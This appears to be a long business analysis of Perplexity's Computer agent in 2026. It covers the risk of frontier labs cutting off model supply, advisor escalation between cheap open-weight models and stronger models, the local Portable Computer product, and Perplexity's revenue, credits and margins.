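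The most direct method is to refuse to sell. If Anthropic did this, Perplexity would have to give its Teammates a different default model. The coffee company's dashboard would probably still appear on Monday, but instructions the owner had adjusted for Claude might produce odd results. Some users had this problem when Perplexity changed Computer's orchestrator in the spring. Anyone who had pinned Claude to avoid such surprises would lose that option.

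A delay in access to new models is harder to notice. A lab could put a new model into its own agent immediately and sell it to other companies a month later. During that month, Perplexity's Computer would still be using the lab's old model, and someone who tried both agents would probably just conclude that Computer was worse. New frontier models appear so often that a month could be a large part of the time a model remains the best at something.

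If a lab raised its price, Perplexity could charge more credits for each job, accept a lower margin, or have Computer send more of the work to cheaper models. Users would see the extra credits, but they might never find out that their work had gone to a cheaper model.

A lab can also sell its model but keep other advantages for its own agent. OpenAI's plugins help make Dots useful, for example, while Perplexity has to build and maintain its own connections to apps. A lab could give its agent a memory system that outsiders can't buy, or train the model to work especially well with its own harness. VentureBeat adds that a lab could degrade the service it gives a competitor. If Claude answered Perplexity's requests more slowly than Anthropic's own, every step of a long job would take longer, and the user would blame Computer.

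### Srinivas's reply

Srinivas told Goldman in February that he wasn't worried about any lab limiting access to its models. "In fact, I got congratulations messages from Anthropic and Google," he said. He argued that labs benefit when other companies use their models in larger workflows, and that Perplexity would adapt if access changed. The competition he saw among labs should make it easier to find another supplier.

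The congratulations are weak evidence because the senders gave up nothing by offering them, they arrived seven months before Dots, and Srinivas didn't mention any from OpenAI. His argument about what labs gain is much stronger, and a simple calculation shows when it holds.

Let *w* be a lab's monthly profit from supplying its model to Perplexity for one Computer user. Let *r* be its profit if that person moved to the lab's own agent. If the lab refuses to supply Perplexity, it loses *w* for every user and gains *r* for each one who moves. Refusing pays only if:

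share of users who move > *w* / *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that *w* is $10 and *r* is $40. The threshold is then 25%. If Perplexity can replace the missing model with one that is nearly as good, most users won't notice and far fewer than a quarter will move, so the lab would lose money by refusing, as Srinivas expects. If the lab's model is clearly the best at the work people bought Computer for, more than a quarter might move, and the lab would make more money by refusing.

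A lab whose model is far ahead may gain more by raising its price than by cutting Perplexity off, because it keeps the wholesale business. In that case, Perplexity should probably worry more about higher bills than about losing access altogether.

A complete boycott of Perplexity is unlikely, even if every lab wants to favour its own agent. Suppose three labs each earn $10 per user from Perplexity and two of them stop selling. If the third takes over their share of the work, it earns $30 per user. It would then lose money by leaving unless its own agent won at least 75% of Perplexity's users, whom the other two labs would also be trying to win. The last supplier therefore has a strong reason to stay, though it could also charge a great deal. Open-weight models would limit the price, since Perplexity can run those itself.

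Switching suppliers does less to protect Perplexity from delays and missing features. A lab can keep a memory system or a few weeks' head start for its own agent and still sell its model, so it gives up little wholesale profit. All the labs can do this without coordinating with each other, so Perplexity could move from Claude to GPT and find that OpenAI's agent had a similar advantage.

The calculation also leaves out what a lab might gain by weakening Perplexity before it grows, and it assumes that the lab has enough computing power to serve everyone, which was not the case in an earlier dispute.

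### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf, a start-up with an AI coding tool, offered Claude to its users. In June 2025 Anthropic reduced Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity but Anthropic refused.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of a report that OpenAI was buying the company, as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. When a lab is short of chips, supplying another company can mean turning away its own customers. The true value of *w* could then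 be close to zero, and the lab would gain by refusing to supply the other company even if hardly any customers moved.

Windsurf had already gone without direct access to Claude 4 on launch day, while the coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it, according to American Bazaar. Anthropic had launched Claude Code a few months earlier, so all four tools were competing with it to some degree. Anthropic apparently objected only to supplying a competitor that was about to belong to another frontier lab. Perplexity is in much the same position as the other three tools were, because it competes with its suppliers' agents but none of those suppliers owns it.

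Windsurf worked around part of the problem. It quickly arranged for other computing companies to provide the older Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4, users could buy access from Anthropic themselves and enter a key that let Windsurf use their account.

Programmers can open accounts with three labs without much trouble, but if Perplexity had to ask Computer's customers to do so, the product would lose its ease of use, one of the main reasons to choose it. Contrasting Computer with OpenClaw, Srinivas told Goldman, "Even your mom can text on the app and delegate tasks."

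### Cursor and SpaceX

Cursor is a closer parallel to Perplexity. It was a coding tool with its own harness and a choice of models from several labs. Developers chose it partly because it seemed neutral between those labs, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). By 2026 it was competing directly with Claude Code and Codex, whose makers also supplied its models.

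In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* describes the purchase as a way to combine Cursor's product with xAI's large clusters of chips. Cursor gave a similar reason in its announcement, saying that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. The two companies had been training models together since April.

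Both Srinivas and his critics can cite this sale. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which had made its name with a harness and a choice of other companies' models, so a company of this kind can be worth a lot. But Cursor wanted better models of its own even though it could buy from all the leading labs. If models were only tools, as Srinivas says, Cursor would have had less reason to join a company that makes them.

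On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI published *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It said that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would not provide any future models before then. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said that it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra, its next model.

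OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor within a limited time after a change of ownership. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. This is probably enough time to test a replacement model and warn customers. Whether Perplexity would get as long depends on its own contracts, which may protect it better than friendly messages would.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement strengthens the rules on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Reuters reports in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) that the agreement also covers the GPT-6 family.

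Even so, Cursor's users may have suffered. OpenAI was using Astra in Dots by 29 September. If it kept to its August statement, Cursor couldn't supply that model directly for at least nine weeks after OpenAI's own agent had it. The delay probably did more harm than the threat to remove the existing models, which got most of the attention.

In both disputes, a lab acted after another model maker had bought the customer or was reported to be buying it. Neither dispute shows a lab cutting off an independent company simply because it sold a competing agent. This is reassuring for Perplexity as long as it stays independent. If it sold itself to a lab, the other labs might reconsider supplying it, and Perplexity could have fewer models to offer under its new owner.

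### Labs that sell their rivals' models

SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build at the start of December (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*), but the product still works with models other than Grok. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that Cursor's harness now also runs SpaceX's separate terminal coding tool, which supports models from Anthropic and Google as well as several open-weight models. With the OpenAI agreement, SpaceX sells models from the three largest labs alongside its own.

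This goes against Shevelenko's prediction that labs wouldn't offer their rivals' models, though he may still be right about Codex. SpaceX bought a product that already offered rivals' models, and removing them would have annoyed its customers. OpenAI would have to add them to Codex, which sells well without them.

A lab that is behind also has more reason to offer other companies' models. If its customers want a better model than it can make, it can keep them by selling them a rival's model, or lose them. A lab with the best model has much less to gain, so any lab that copies Perplexity's approach will probably be one that is trying to catch up. The strongest labs may not do so while they remain ahead.

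A lab that sells its rivals' models also depends on those rivals, who have more reason to distrust it than to distrust Perplexity. OpenAI's complaint about xAI concerned the misuse of its technology by a company that trains competing models. Perplexity also trains models, mostly by adapting open-weight ones, so a supplier might ask it for similar promises. But OpenAI eventually accepted SpaceX as a customer, and Perplexity is easier for it to accept than SpaceX was.

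Perplexity can argue that it would choose among models more fairly than an orchestrator in Grok Build, which might favour Grok because its owner makes that model. Ehsan's point about neutrality suggests that some developers would care about this. Others will be content if they can select their favourite model themselves.

Grok Build shows that customers don't need an independent company to get models from all the main labs in one product, although it is for programmers and the coffee company's owner probably wouldn't use it to compare delivery terms. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was a similar, earlier example, and seems to have offered Claude 4 from the day the model was released. A very large software company can offer a choice of models to its existing customers, while Perplexity would have to persuade those customers to pay for another subscription.

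### What Perplexity owns

If any model can become unavailable, Perplexity's long-term position depends on the parts of Computer that the company controls. The most important is its search index. Perplexity began selling access to the index about four months before Computer's launch, through a search API that other companies' software can connect to. Its executives told VentureBeat that four of the "Mag Seven", the largest American technology companies, were already using the API in their products at significant scale. One executive argued that such companies test a service rigorously before relying on it.

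Perplexity didn't identify the four customers. If the claim is accurate, it is good evidence that the index works well, but weaker evidence that Perplexity has bargaining power over the labs that supply its models. The "Magnificent Seven" usually refers to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among them, and Alphabet's Google has its own search engine, so it is unlikely to need Perplexity's. Perplexity could answer a lab's threat with one of its own only if that lab depended on the index, whoever else uses it.

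The executives also said that search companies like Exa, which sell only an API, can't improve their results the way Perplexity does, because they have no consumer product to learn from. This is a fair point about Exa, but OpenAI can learn the same way from ChatGPT's much larger audience.

The index's main value is that it stays the same when Computer's models change. If Perplexity replaced Claude with GPT, the coffee company's sub-agents would still find the same eight price lists. This makes it easier to change suppliers, but a supplier could still build a good index of its own.

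Perplexity also owns the Comet browser, and its executives described the browser agent based on Comet's technology as central to Computer. Dots have browsers too, so having one is no longer unusual.

Owning a browser doesn't guarantee access to websites either. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, sued Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of customers' accounts, and won a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. The court rejected another attempt by Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*,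 reported in May that the judge had set the trial for 27 September 2027. The ruling relied on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's machine to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, so those servers never contact Amazon directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the result could be different if an agent's maker uses its own servers to contact the website, and that Amazon may still be able to sue over its terms of service. Computer normally browses from Perplexity's cloud, so the ruling may protect it much less than Comet.

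Finally, Perplexity owns its record of the work people give it. Asplund suggests this could become a more lasting barrier to competitors than the company's earlier leads. Part of the record is specific to particular customers. After six months, the coffee company's Teammate might have recorded which rivals matter, how the owner likes the charts and which delivery terms are misleading. The owner wouldn't want to explain all that again to Duet. But someone who had started with Duet would be just as reluctant to leave it, and the labs already have many more users.

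The other part is a comparison that no single lab can easily make. Perplexity can see how Claude, GPT and Gemini perform on the same kinds of job for the same kinds of customer. It can use this to choose models and to bargain, because it can tell a lab roughly how much work it would move elsewhere after a price rise. However, Perplexity has to rebuild the record whenever the models change. Knowing how well Opus 4.6 planned jobs in February would have done little to help it choose between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 in November.

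## Replacing some frontier models with cheaper open ones

Computer kept working after Perplexity replaced Claude with GPT as its orchestrator in the spring, which showed that it was model-agnostic. But Perplexity was still buying its most important model from a lab that sold a competing agent. To be independent, Perplexity would have to be able to lose any one supplier and still produce work that customers would pay for. If only Claude could build the coffee company's dashboard, for example, Perplexity would still depend on Claude for that work, even if it could select GPT from a menu.

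Open-weight models could make Perplexity less dependent on all the frontier labs at once. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Perplexity can download the model and run it on its own servers, so Z.ai can't later raise the price or slow the service. Perplexity can also post-train it for the work Computer does. Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so Perplexity uses advisor escalation, in which a cheap model does the work and calls a stronger one when it needs help.

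### How a cheap model asks for help

Anthropic had introduced a version of this for its own models in April, three months before Perplexity previewed one. Computer originally had a strong model plan the job and hand parts of it to others, some of them cheaper. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reverses this by putting the cheaper model in charge. If one were building the coffee company's dashboard with Claude Opus as its advisor, the job might go like this:

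1. The cheap model starts alone. It opens the rivals' websites, saves their prices and plans the page.
2. It reaches a decision it might get wrong. Three rivals include delivery in their prices and five don't, and it isn't sure how to compare them.
3. It calls the advisor, and the system sends Opus the whole record of the job so far.
4. Opus replies with a short piece of advice, such as to work out the delivered price of a kilogram of beans for every rival. It doesn't use any tools or do any of the work.
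5. The cheap model follows the advice and continues. It may ask again before it declares the dashboard finished.

The advice is typically only 400 to 700 tokens long, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, so the cheap model still does nearly all the writing. In Anthropic's tests, an Opus advisor raised Claude Sonnet's score on a coding benchmark by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. Some of that saving may be because Sonnet used extra "thinking" only when it worked alone. With an advisor, the smaller Haiku's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, rose from 19.7% to 41.2%.

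Anthropic's tool requires Claude models in both roles. Perplexity can pair an open-weight model with an advisor from any lab that will sell to it, which is an advantage of being model-agnostic.

### Knowing when to ask

The cheap model may build the whole dashboard on a misunderstanding that Opus would have caught if it calls Opus for advice too rarely. Calling too often makes the customer pay for advice on minor choices, such as the colour of a chart. The model can also call too early, before it has gathered enough information about the job for the advice to be useful.

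Anthropic has measured both kinds of failure. Haiku tended to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks, and firmer instructions to do so before editing anything raised its pass rate by about 7.5 points. Very similar instructions lowered scores on a web-reading benchmark by about 4 points. In another test, a reminder to ask on the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points on tasks where the model would normally wait until at least the seventh.

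Written instructions don't distinguish between easy and difficult jobs. In post-training, a model can be shown many complete jobs and their outcomes, so that it learns to recognise when it is likely to fail. It also has to learn when to follow its advisor. Ignoring the advice wastes the money spent on it, but if the model always follows it, it may discard a correct price it has just read on a rival's website.

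Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the decision as a comparison of costs. In Shaikh's version, the cheap model hands over the rest of the job. If it takes advice and finishes the job itself, it has to pay for the remaining steps either way, so the rule becomes simpler. It should ask when:

*b* < *q* − *c* / *L*

Here *b* is the model's chance of success without help, *q* is its chance with help, *c* is the cost of asking and *L* is the cost of a wrong result. Suppose advice costs 50 cents and raises the chance of success to 90%. If a mistake would cost the coffee company $5, the model should ask whenever its own chance is below 80%. If a mistake would cost only $1, it should ask when its chance is below 40%.

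Estimating *b* in the middle of a job is the hard part. A model that assigns a 95% probability to a price including delivery won't request help, even if it is right about such things only half the time. Shaikh finds that these confident mistakes are the main source of unnecessary cost, and that improving estimates of success matters more than improving the router. A first test with two small coding models confirmed two of the theory's three predictions.

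The timing of a handover to a stronger model also matters. *LEASH* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer and can hand over partway through a task. On tasks that were likely to need help, its method succeeded 64.6% of the time at $0.67 per task. Shuffling the moments of handover lowered the success rate to 60.4% and raised the cost to $0.79. The method also beat sending randomly chosen tasks to the stronger model, a sensible minimum standard for such systems.

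### An open model as orchestrator

In July Perplexity previewed a version of GLM-5.2 that it had post-trained to be Computer's orchestrator. The company said that with a frontier model as advisor, the new orchestrator matched Claude Opus 4.8 at about a third of the cost. If it does as well in ordinary use, Perplexity can move orchestration, the most important job in Computer, to a model it runs itself without giving customers worse results.

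The claim comes from Perplexity itself and covers GLM and the advisor together. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the original GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than Opus 4.8 at software work.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% |
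| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% |

GLM was about as good as Opus at answering hard science questions, but an orchestrator has to carry out long jobs, which are more like the software tests. The post-training and the advisor would therefore have had to improve GLM's performance a lot. They may have done so, since Perplexity was training the model for one product and CAISI tested it without that training.

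CAISI's results also suggest being cautious about companies' own comparisons. Z.ai had placed GLM's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found GLM significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose problems are not public.

The newsletter Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* was more enthusiastic, calling GLM the first open-weight model to feel right as a general agent in coding harnesses. But a model can perform poorly in a harness built for another. Rox, which makes AI agents for sales work, reports in *GLM-5.2 vs. Frontier Models* that it gave GLM ten customers' requests for slide decks, using a harness originally tuned for Opus. GLM produced only three on the first attempt. Rox described this as a test of how well the model fitted its agent. Perplexity can avoid some of this trouble by training GLM to use Computer's own tools,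 but the result shows that switching models may take much more work than just selecting a new one.

### Portable Computer

On 25 August Perplexity launched Portable Computer, which runs the whole agent on the user's own hardware. It works on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine that Nvidia listed at $4,699, and on Linux computers with a powerful enough Nvidia graphics card. Users can choose Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B or PPLX 27B, a version that Perplexity post-trained on its own harness. Both have 27 billion parameters, few enough to fit on one of these machines.

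A model of this size needs a simpler harness than Claude does. Qwen's makers advertise a context window of about 260,000 tokens, but Nuñez (2026) reports in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* that Perplexity found the model began to struggle beyond 100,000. Perplexity therefore wrote short instructions, provided only a few core tools and set extra skills to load when a job needs them.

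According to *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (Deutscher, 2026), Portable Computer also summarises long prompts to keep them below 100,000 tokens. Like a sub-agent's summary, this context compaction can leave out details, and the model may then lack the information that would lead it to request help.

When the local model gets stuck, Portable Computer asks the user for permission to send that step to a frontier model. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* points out that a supposedly local agent would be much less private if it quietly used the cloud whenever a task became difficult. But a job that gets stuck at midnight may have to wait until morning for approval. The user also has to judge whether the step contains anything confidential, which is easier with a question about chart design than with a table of costs.

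### What the advisor is worth

Perplexity reported results for the local model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The costs are estimates.

| Setup | Tasks solved | Cloud cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B alone | 59.6% | $0 |
| Qwen with Claude Opus 5 as advisor | 73.0% | $0.415 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | $0.65 |

The advisor closed 59% of the gap between Qwen and Opus for 64% of the price of Opus. Over 100 tasks, a customer would pay $41.50 for 13.4 more solutions than Qwen found alone, or about $3.10 for each extra one. Using Opus throughout would raise the bill to $65 but add 22.8 solutions, at a slightly lower price of about $2.85 each.

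Assigning tasks at random would do about as well. If the customer gave a random 59 of the 100 tasks to Opus and the rest to Qwen, the two would be expected to solve about 73 for roughly $38. The difference from $41.50 is small and could be due to chance or to the estimates. Still, Perplexity's pair doesn't pass the minimum test that *LEASH* set, so these figures aren't evidence that Qwen asked for help at the right times.

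Qwen fails about 40 of the 100 tasks by itself. A system that could identify those tasks in advance and send only them to Opus would solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. It would cost about $26 if those tasks were average in price, but they are probably harder and more expensive than average.

One advantage of the advisor over sending whole tasks to Opus at random is that most of the work stays on the user's machine. For many customers this will matter more than the savings. The advisor saves 23.5 cents per task compared with using Opus throughout, so a $4,699 machine would pay for itself after about 20,000 tasks, not counting electricity. For someone satisfied with Qwen alone, it would take about 7,200. The savings are more attractive to a company that already owns the hardware.

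### Less dependence, but on more countries

If every frontier lab refused to supply the advisor, Portable Computer's score on this test would fall from 73.0% to 59.6%. That is a serious loss, but the agent would still work. If only one lab refused, Perplexity could limit the loss by using another lab's model as advisor. A lab can also restrict how customers use its advice. When the newest Opus model is the advisor, Anthropic's tool encrypts the advice so that the customer can't read it, which makes it harder to train another model on it. Perplexity can send Opus an ordinary request instead, but Anthropic might object if Perplexity used the replies to train its own orchestrator.

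The advisor could also be an open-weight model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Kimi's score is higher than Opus 5's in Perplexity's tests. The comparison is rough, because the test harnesses may differ and the models' makers ran most of the tests Mozilla collected. Perplexity could run a model like Kimi in its own data centres and let smaller models consult it, and might then not need a frontier lab for command-line work.

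Closed models have a clearer lead in the office work that people often give to Computer. Mozilla reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3 on a test of professional tasks. On the usual scale for Elo, a rating system from chess, a lead of that size means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. A customer would sometimes notice the difference, but Kimi would do better on more than a third of the jobs.

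By December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December it was 93 days behind the best public closed models, meaning that one of them had reached its score that much earlier. On its own index, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

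Three months matters little for the coffee company's dashboard, since Computer could already attempt such jobs with February's models and reading rivals' price lists hasn't become harder. It matters more for jobs that only the newest models can do. Customers with those jobs can go directly to a lab's agent, so Perplexity will need that lab's model to keep them.

Relying on open-weight models also means relying largely on China. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. Perplexity keeps customers' data away from the models' developers by running the models in American data centres, but it can't make the developers publish their next models. American policy could change too. Mozilla reports that the American government debated a ban in the summer before deciding against one.

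Some customers will also worry about how a Chinese model behaves. Perplexity addressed one such worry in 2025 with R1 1776, for which it post-trained the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China. An orchestrator that reads unfamiliar web pages also has to resist prompt injection. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks designed for it better than other open-weight models did, though not as well as the American closed models.

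American open-weight models would reduce the political risk, but they are further behind the leading closed models. Raschka put the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Perplexity also planned a version of its orchestrator built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, and said that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning would come to Portable Computer. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard*, describes Lightning as a 30-billion-parameter model for specialised tasks within larger systems, which sounds more like a sub-agent than an orchestrator. Nvidia, which was reportedly considering an investment in Perplexity, would then supply both the model and the hardware it runs on.

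### Whether Perplexity can stay neutral

Shevelenko said in May that Perplexity had no reason to prefer its own models. That claim is harder to accept now that the company has paid to train an orchestrator. Perplexity may save money whenever that model does work Claude would otherwise have done.

This could affect how often the model requests help. Under the rule above, Perplexity may pay for the help while the customer bears the consequences of a wrong result. A company worried about its margins could train the model to request help less often than the customer would want, and the customer would find this hard to notice because a dashboard appears either way. Portable Computer creates the opposite incentive. Local work uses no credits, so Perplexity earns more when the model uses the cloud, though the user can refuse to allow it.

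Training its own models may also make Perplexity less model-agnostic. According to Nuñez, Perplexity argued in a paper published with Portable Computer that a local agent's model and harness have to be designed together. This resembles the argument for a "symbiosis" between model, harness and product, which favours the labs. An orchestrator trained with Claude as its advisor might learn to make the kinds of requests that Claude handles well. Perplexity could still replace Claude with GPT, but it might have to retrain the orchestrator to get equally good results.

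In June users could still pick Computer's orchestrator on the website, but the phone app offered only Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the blog post *Trying Out Perplexity Max* (2026). Portable Computer will let people bring their own model, Tom's Guide reports. A customer who suspected that the in-house orchestrator relied too little on other models could give the same job to Opus and compare the results and the credits used.

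Businesses can also choose which models to use themselves. In August Nvidia released NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that lets developers build a router for their own mix of open and closed models. Nvidia makes models too, but it earns far more from chips, so it has less reason than a lab to care which model a business uses. The coffee company's owner would need a programmer to set up Switchyard, which doesn't include Perplexity's search index.

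## Revenue, costs and valuation since the launch

An agent that works for hours can use more computing than its user's monthly subscription covers, which rarely happened with an answer engine. A company can deal with this by using cheaper models or by charging users for the work their agents do. Perplexity began charging for agents' work when it launched Computer.

### From a flat fee to credits

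A flat subscription suits a search product because each answer is cheap and people ask a limited number of questions a day. An agent's jobs can be much longer. At the 16 cents a step that Perplexity measured in its study, two 100-step jobs cost $32, more than the $20 a Pro subscriber pays each month.

Max still cost $200 a month at launch, but Perplexity now metered Computer's work in credits, with 10,000 included. If the whole fee went on credits, each would cost two cents, though Max includes other things too. Metering makes heavy users pay more. Under a flat fee, light users subsidise heavy ones, and a product that does people's work for them attracts heavy users.

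Suppose the coffee company's first dashboard takes 1,500 credits and each Monday's update takes 300. The owner would use 2,700 in a four-week month and have plenty left. But if an agent watched the eight rivals all day and used 500 credits daily, it would need about 15,000 a month, so the owner would have to buy more credits or have it check less often.

Customers also pay for Computer's mistakes. If it spends 500 credits on the wrong task, the customer loses $10, at two cents a credit, and pays again for the second attempt.

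Perplexity had also reduced what subscribers got for a flat fee. Between late 2025 and early 2026, it cut the limit on Deep Research, a feature that runs many searches and writes a long report, from roughly 500 queries a day to as few as 20 a month, according to VentureBeat. Subscribers complained. In the week of Computer's launch, the site TestingCatalog found an unreleased settings page that would let people buy extra credits.

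Perplexity's plan for businesses cost $40 per user a month in June (Dina, 2026, *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file*), twice the price of Pro and a fifth of the price of Max.

### A year of revenue figures

Perplexity and the press usually annualise its revenue by multiplying one month's figure by twelve. For example, the company told investors it expected to reach $127 million in 2025, which The Information converted to $10.5 million a month.

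Perplexity's annualised revenue rose from under $250 million at the start of 2026 to over $750 million by August, according to Le Fil IA's *Nvidia envisage d'investir dans Perplexity* (2026). These are the best-sourced figures for the year, and the article is a French summary of an August report by The Information, *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation*. Singh (2026), in *Perplexity Tops $450M ARR After Record-Breaking Month*, cites the Financial Times for an intermediate figure of more than $450 million. The newest report, 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), is a one-line item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, which attributes to Perplexity's chief executive the statement that annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion. The valuation of more than $30 billion that Nvidia was discussing compares with $20 billion the previous autumn, as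 reported by Hawley in *Perplexity Raises $200M at $20B Valuation in AI Search Push*.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nearly $200 million | Hawley |
| Start of 2026 | Under $250 million | The Information |
| March 2026 | About $454 million | Financial Times, cited by Singh |
| April 2026 | $500 million | Estimate by Sacra, in Asplund |
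| August 2026 | Over $750 million | The Information |
| November 2026 | Just over $1 billion | Srinivas |

Perplexity won't take in $1 billion in 2026, because its revenue was much lower in the earlier months. It started the year earning less than $21 million a month, and $1 billion a year requires about $83 million a month.

Credits also make annualised figures less reliable. Suppose the coffee company pays $200 for Max and buys $300 of extra credits in the month it studies a new market. Annualising that month's $500 gives $6,000, but the company will spend only $2,700 over the year if it never buys extra credits again. With many customers, some of these bursts cancel out, but not if a lot of people try a new agent in the same month and then lose interest.

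Revenue kept rising after the spring, so most of the early customers probably did not lose interest, or others replaced them.

### How much of the growth came from Computer

In March, Computer's first full month, annualised revenue rose about 50% from February, which implies a February figure of roughly $303 million. Singh attributes the increase to both product changes and the new way of charging. The two effects are hard to separate, since some of the extra revenue came from people who wanted an agent, but some may have come from people who reached a tighter limit and paid for more of the same service.

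Revenue then grew more steadily, by between 10% and 11% a month from March to August and again from August to November. If March had been an ordinary month too, the November figure would have been about $740 million instead of $1 billion. By this rough method, about a quarter of Perplexity's current revenue comes from the jump in the month after the launch. The method leaves out anything Computer contributed to later growth, which could be a lot.

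Perplexity's revenue grew only slightly faster with Computer than it had in 2025, which makes Computer look less important. Executives said at the February briefing that revenue had grown 4.7 times in 2025 and the number of users 3.7 times, so revenue per user rose by about 27%. If revenue had kept growing at the 2025 rate from $250 million, it would have reached about $680 million in late August and $970 million by mid-November.

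But companies rarely keep growing nearly fivefold a year as they get bigger. Perplexity's growth averaged about 14% a month in 2025, and in 2026 it was lower than that outside March. Computer may have kept the company growing at about its 2025 pace when it would otherwise have slowed.

Perplexity was counting on rapid growth before it planned Computer. The investor pitch that projected $127 million for 2025 also projected $656 million by the end of 2026, when the company was still trying to sell subscriptions to a search service. Srinivas later told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that he was aiming for $1 billion in recurring revenue by 2026, according to it-daily's *CEO Aravind Srinivas*. Perplexity reached that target with Computer, which did not exist when he set it.

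India was another source of growth. In July 2025 the Indian phone company Bharti Airtel began offering all of its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro. As the first of those free years ended in mid-2026, some people started paying. Sacra estimates that revenue from Indian subscriptions and in-app purchases was about 60% higher between February and mid-August than while the offer was open. The estimate doesn't separate automatic renewals from deliberate purchases, so it may include people who forgot to cancel. It also doesn't show how much India contributes to Perplexity's total revenue.

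Under similar deals, buyers of some Motorola phones get three months of Perplexity Pro, and American federal agencies can use a version of the product at almost no cost for up to 18 months. These deals could bring in paying customers for years, regardless of how Computer performs.

The press mostly gives Computer partial credit for Perplexity's growth. Le Fil IA attributes the growth up to August "in part" to Computer, and Ehsan (2026), in *Perplexity Wants a $30 Billion Valuation Before Its 2028 IPO*, writes that demand for it helped. Partial credit seems right because, although use of Computer grew quickly in its first three months, customers pay more for running more jobs only after they use up the credits included in their plan.

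### What Perplexity keeps

When a customer pays Perplexity to have Claude plan a job, some of the money goes to Anthropic. Perplexity's gross profit is the revenue left after it pays this and the other direct costs of providing the service, and its gross margin is that profit as a share of revenue. The company still has to pay its staff and other expenses out of the gross profit.

Suppose that $60 of every $100 in revenue goes to model suppliers, leaving aside other direct costs. The table shows how price changes would affect that $100 worth of work. All the figures are invented.

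| Change | Customer pays | Models cost | Perplexity keeps | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $60 | $40 | 40% |
| Suppliers raise prices by 10% | $100 | $66 | $34 | 34% |
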